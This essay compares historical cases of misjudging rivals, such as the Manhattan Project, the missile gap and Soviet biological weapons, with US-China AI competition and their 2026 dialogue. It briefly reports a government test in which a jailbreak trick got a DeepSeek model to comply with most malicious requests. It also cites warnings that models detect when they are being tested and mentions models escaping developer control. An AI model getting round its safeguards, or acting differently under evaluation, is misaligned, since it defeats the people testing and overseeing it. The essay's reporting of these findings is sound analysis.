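Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split, and refugee physicists in Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. They knew how good their former colleagues were, and they had noticed that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the American bomb programme in September 1942, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that until he had positive knowledge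 to the contrary, he assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry.

Germany's nuclear effort was small. According to Mark Walker's history *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the German army decided early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. A few groups of physicists kept trying to build a reactor. Their last attempt, at Haigerloch in early 1945, failed to sustain a chain reaction, something the Americans had achieved in December 1942.

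British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme, but Groves wanted proof. He relied on Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for laboratories, papers and physicists. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg. They convinced him that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon, as he recounted in his book *Alsos* (1947).

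The news that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb made little difference to the American programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after hearing it, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. The programme had employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, the United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

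The decision to start is easy to defend. If letting Hitler win the race would have been 50 times as bad as building a bomb unnecessarily, the trust threshold was 50/51, or about 98%, and nobody in 1942 could have been that sure of German restraint. After Strasbourg that confidence was reasonable, but by then the programme no longer depended on what Germany was doing. A government that starts racing because it fears a rival may continue for other reasons once it no longer does.

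American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission to avoid helping Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed their silence in the journals, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it (David Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994). Flerov was right, though he couldn't tell from the silence how far the Americans had got.

### The missile gap

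The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. American intelligence agencies used National Intelligence Estimates to forecast how many ICBMs it would deploy. The CIA later published several of these estimates in *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996).

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
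| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

Early forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force depended heavily on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the leadership wanted a large force quickly. Analysts had a fair idea of that capacity, but they mistook it for what Soviet leaders would do. The first Soviet ICBM was a huge rocket that took hours to prepare for launch, and the leaders chose to deploy only a handful while they waited for a better design.

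American intelligence agencies had no photographs of a large deployed Soviet missile force. U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union before one was shot down there in May 1960, so the agencies could not tell whether the country had few missiles or had hidden them well. In August 1960 the Air Force expected 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected 50. The Air Force had the most to gain from a larger American force of land-based missiles.

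The first successful Corona satellite returned its film in August 1960, and within about a year satellite pictures had allowed the agencies to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25. By then the United States was already building more missiles. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and early in 1961 his administration sped up the building of missile submarines and expanded production capacity for the new Minuteman missile. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

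In October 1961 the Pentagon corrected the mistake by announcing that the United States was well ahead. Some historians think this public exposure of Soviet weakness contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year, although he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

### Biological weapons after 1969

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. The country destroyed its stockpile and turned part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, over to cancer research. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections.

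The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the government set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, an organisation that hid weapons work inside apparently civilian research. At its height the whole programme employed roughly 60,000 people.

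In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists thought the explanation plausible. Western governments began to learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, about 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, and two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the Sverdlovsk victims had been downwind of the plant. Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into its biological facilities but never opened its military laboratories to them.

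Anyone who treated the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention as good evidence of Soviet restraint was badly wrong. That doesn't mean the United States should have kept its own biological weapons. Nixon's advisers thought they added little to a country with nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack by other means. The United States therefore lost little by giving them up while the Soviet Union kept building them, and it needed very little trust to do so. Misjudging the Soviet Union did more harm to defence against biological attack, because Western governments had little idea what they might have to defend against.

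Soviet officials may have made the opposite mistake about the United States. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. He changed his mind after he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a hidden programme. He wrote for American readers years after the events and had joined the Soviet programme only in the mid-1970s, so his memoir is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders thought in 1969.

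The United States had also given the Soviet Union reasons to doubt its restraint. Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. According to Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, American intelligence had used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about a secret biological weapons programme. If so, American intelligence was undermining the restraint that other parts of the government were practising.

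Fear probably wasn't the only motive. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapons. The United States made a real sacrifice when it destroyed its stockpile and closed laboratories, but no Soviet inspectors were there to see it. Much of the archive remains closed, so historians can't say whether a believable American renunciation would have stopped the Soviet programme.

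### Why these cases give no error rate

Historians return to these three cases because somebody was badly wrong, and accurate estimates attract less attention. The cases, two exaggerated threats and one missed threat, therefore can't show how often governments overestimate their rivals. Other examples would change the proportion. In July 1949, for example, the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later.

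To measure how often analysts misjudge rivals, a researcher would have to collect every judgement they made over some period, including the routine correct ones, and compare each with what archives later revealed. Even then, an estimate that turned out wrong may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time.

### What Washington and Beijing can see of each other

American officials can examine Chinese AI models more closely than Chinese officials can examine American ones. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and test the models. In September 2025 DeepSeek also published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature*, in which it described safety tests and said that training the model to reason cost $294,000. Most of the best American models are available only as a service, though their developers publish system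 cards. Neither side learns much this way about its rival's unreleased models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested several DeepSeek models in 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This suggests that DeepSeek had taken less care over safeguards, but not that it was racing, because a company can neglect safeguards while staying well behind the frontier. Chinese readers may also discount tests by a department that promotes American AI. Such tests are also becoming harder to do well, because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns, it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

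Chips give the United States its best evidence of Chinese capability. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under American licences, so officials in Washington know roughly how many they order. The count leaves out smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. In November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on renting, which may reduce the practice but could also make more of the work harder to detect. China has much less control over American supply, and has to rely on company reports, satellite images and the press to estimate the size of American data centres.

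Chinese plans are public too. The government's 2017 AI plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using the technology, and sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China also requires companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the authorities. A 2024 standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". It is fair for a Chinese official to point out that China had binding rules when most American safety commitments were voluntary, and for an American to answer that many of those rules protect the Communist Party rather than the public.

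Chinese developers have made safety commitments of their own. Zhipu AI was one of 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and that December 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to test their models for dangers and to be more open about safety. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a frontier safety framework with thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. But few Chinese companies have published detailed frameworks for their own models. Three of the five companies graded D or D− in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index were Chinese, but the other two, Meta and xAI, were American.

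Both governments presumably also have secret intelligence, which may be better than anything public. But secret estimates can be wrong too, as they were about the missile gap. An analyst who finds no trace of a vast Chinese training project has to decide whether it doesn't exist or China has hidden it. The Air Force faced a similar question about Soviet launch sites. An outsider who hears that classified evidence proves the rival is racing can't tell how the analyst decided.

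### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Those who think China is in the same race can cite statements by the heads of Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. In April 2023 China's top leaders called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal.

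By contrast, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, and that talk of a race could bring one about. The AI Plus targets fit his view, because a government racing to superintelligence would be unlikely to measure its success mainly by the spread of ordinary AI products. But the government could be pursuing both wide adoption and superintelligence, and a secret project would not appear in a public plan.

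China's behaviour in the chip market is harder to interpret. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they wanted to develop their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country racing to superintelligence as fast as it can would probably buy every good chip it could get, but it might also refuse them to avoid depending on a rival that could cut off supplies. Suppose that a racing China would leave chips unbought 30% of the time, and a China that wasn't racing would do so 60% of the time. An official who started out thinking the two equally likely should then lower their estimate of the chance of a race from 50% to 33%, which is a useful change but leaves plenty of doubt.

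Even if China seems unlikely to be racing, its pace may reflect a shortage of chips rather than restraint. If so, it could accelerate when it had more chips, or when an American pause gave it a chance to take the lead. Public evidence supports the claim that some Chinese companies want superintelligence, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the Chinese government is directing a race to build it. There is little public evidence about whether China would slow down if the United States did.

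Chinese analysts face a similar problem with the United States, and they have more evidence that their rival is racing. Several American companies openly aim for superintelligence, a commission that advises Congress has recommended a national programme, and the president calls the technology "super intelligence" and wants his country to lead in it. An analyst in Beijing who gave little weight to Amodei's essays and OpenAI's pauses could easily conclude that the United States was committed to racing.

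### The race as a reason not to slow down

During a state visit to Washington in late September 2026, President Xi Jinping argued that China and the United States had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). President Donald Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He repeated the point in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he also called for care with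 a technology he thought "almost completely good".

The argument against slowing down holds if China will race whatever America does, or if falling behind China is worse than the dangers of the race. But if China would slow down in response to an American slowdown, the argument contributes to the race, because Beijing has to plan around an American promise never to slow down. Trump himself may not be fully committed to the argument. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a Fox News report from the same week in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

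Bessent has a more specific reason for speed, which is that he thinks American companies' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems. A lead does help against such attacks, but that doesn't mean the leader must go as fast as it can. Bessent also thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, the United States could have room for some delay, although Amodei estimates the gap between models at six to 12 months, which would leave less time.

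Not all American politicians accept the argument. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Supporters of that view would still have to explain what should happen if China went ahead. A ban that both countries could verify would be much easier to defend than one that applied only to the United States.

### How each side reads the other's safety talk

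When the Trump administration proposed talks on AI risk in July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators thought it did so out of fear that China was gaining an advantage. According to Asia Times, they pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, and expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. Karpf was later suspicious of Amodei's proposals for a similar reason.

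The Commerce Department tightened the controls four months later, on 16 November, in the same week as the summit in Shenzhen. It restricted China's access to advanced chips, including the use of chips in data centres abroad. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. The rule gives Beijing no reason to believe in American restraint, because a country that only wanted to win would also restrict its rival's chips. An American can still see the rule and the dialogue as consistent, since both are meant to reduce danger from Chinese AI. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

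Chinese officials often describe such measures as an abuse of the word "security". Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that he opposed politicising cooperation and stretching the idea of security too far, Minh Phương reported in *Trung Quốc*. Wang also wanted the two countries to turn their leaders' agreements into specific policies. An analysis from Fudan University treats the talks on AI risk and the "long game" over advanced chips as parts of the same negotiation. If Chinese officials share this view, they may expect concessions on chips in return for any AI limits they accept.

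Americans have their own reasons to distrust Chinese statements. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, but a country that is behind in AI gains if the country ahead slows down, so he might make the same appeal even if he didn't fear an accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies. This suggests that Chinese officers would feel pressure to let AI decide, though Xi may still be sincere, since a leader can want both speed and human control.

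Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But he still expected them to cooperate. Some of each side's safety talk can be useful even if the other doesn't fully believe it. Both worry about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, and they can work together against such groups even if each thinks the other is racing.

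### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

An account from Fudan University traces US-China talks on AI to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco, which led to a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China confirmed that the two governments would start a new formal dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gave it senior leaders and a regular schedule, but also meant that disputes over tariffs or chips could disrupt it.

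At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they described the agreement slightly differently. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence throughout. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it would become more serious if the two sides had to agree on which models a limit covered. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, had expected them to start with basic terms such as what counts as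 a frontier model.

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but Berkowitz noted in September that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

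In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and to give advance notice of certain missile tests. A similar agreement on AI might require notice when a model escapes its developer's control or attacks computers in the other country. This could reduce the false alarms that Schelling described, because a government would be less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

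A channel for reporting incidents wouldn't tell either side how fast the other was advancing. If a secret model caused an incident, a government would also have to choose between concealing the incident and revealing that the model existed. Soviet officials faced a similar choice after the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, and they lied. A lack of reports could therefore mean either that nothing had gone wrong or that a government was hiding an incident.

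The next exchange was due in November, and UDN reported that the two sides had settled on the 27th. Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, described the meeting as upcoming. By 28 November, neither government seems to have published an account of the meeting, or any terms on verification or on which incidents they would have to report.

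Bessent said Xi and Trump had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA noted that this didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, because a commander who approves whatever the machine recommends is technically involved. Liao feared that commanders under wartime pressure would come to do that unless the two countries defined which decisions humans must make.

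Abiri proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. When a model's weights are published, a government could check some of the results itself by testing the model. The United States could do this immediately with many Chinese models. To test closed American models, China would need access on terms that let its testers look for dangerous capabilities, and American companies would have to worry about what else those testers might learn.
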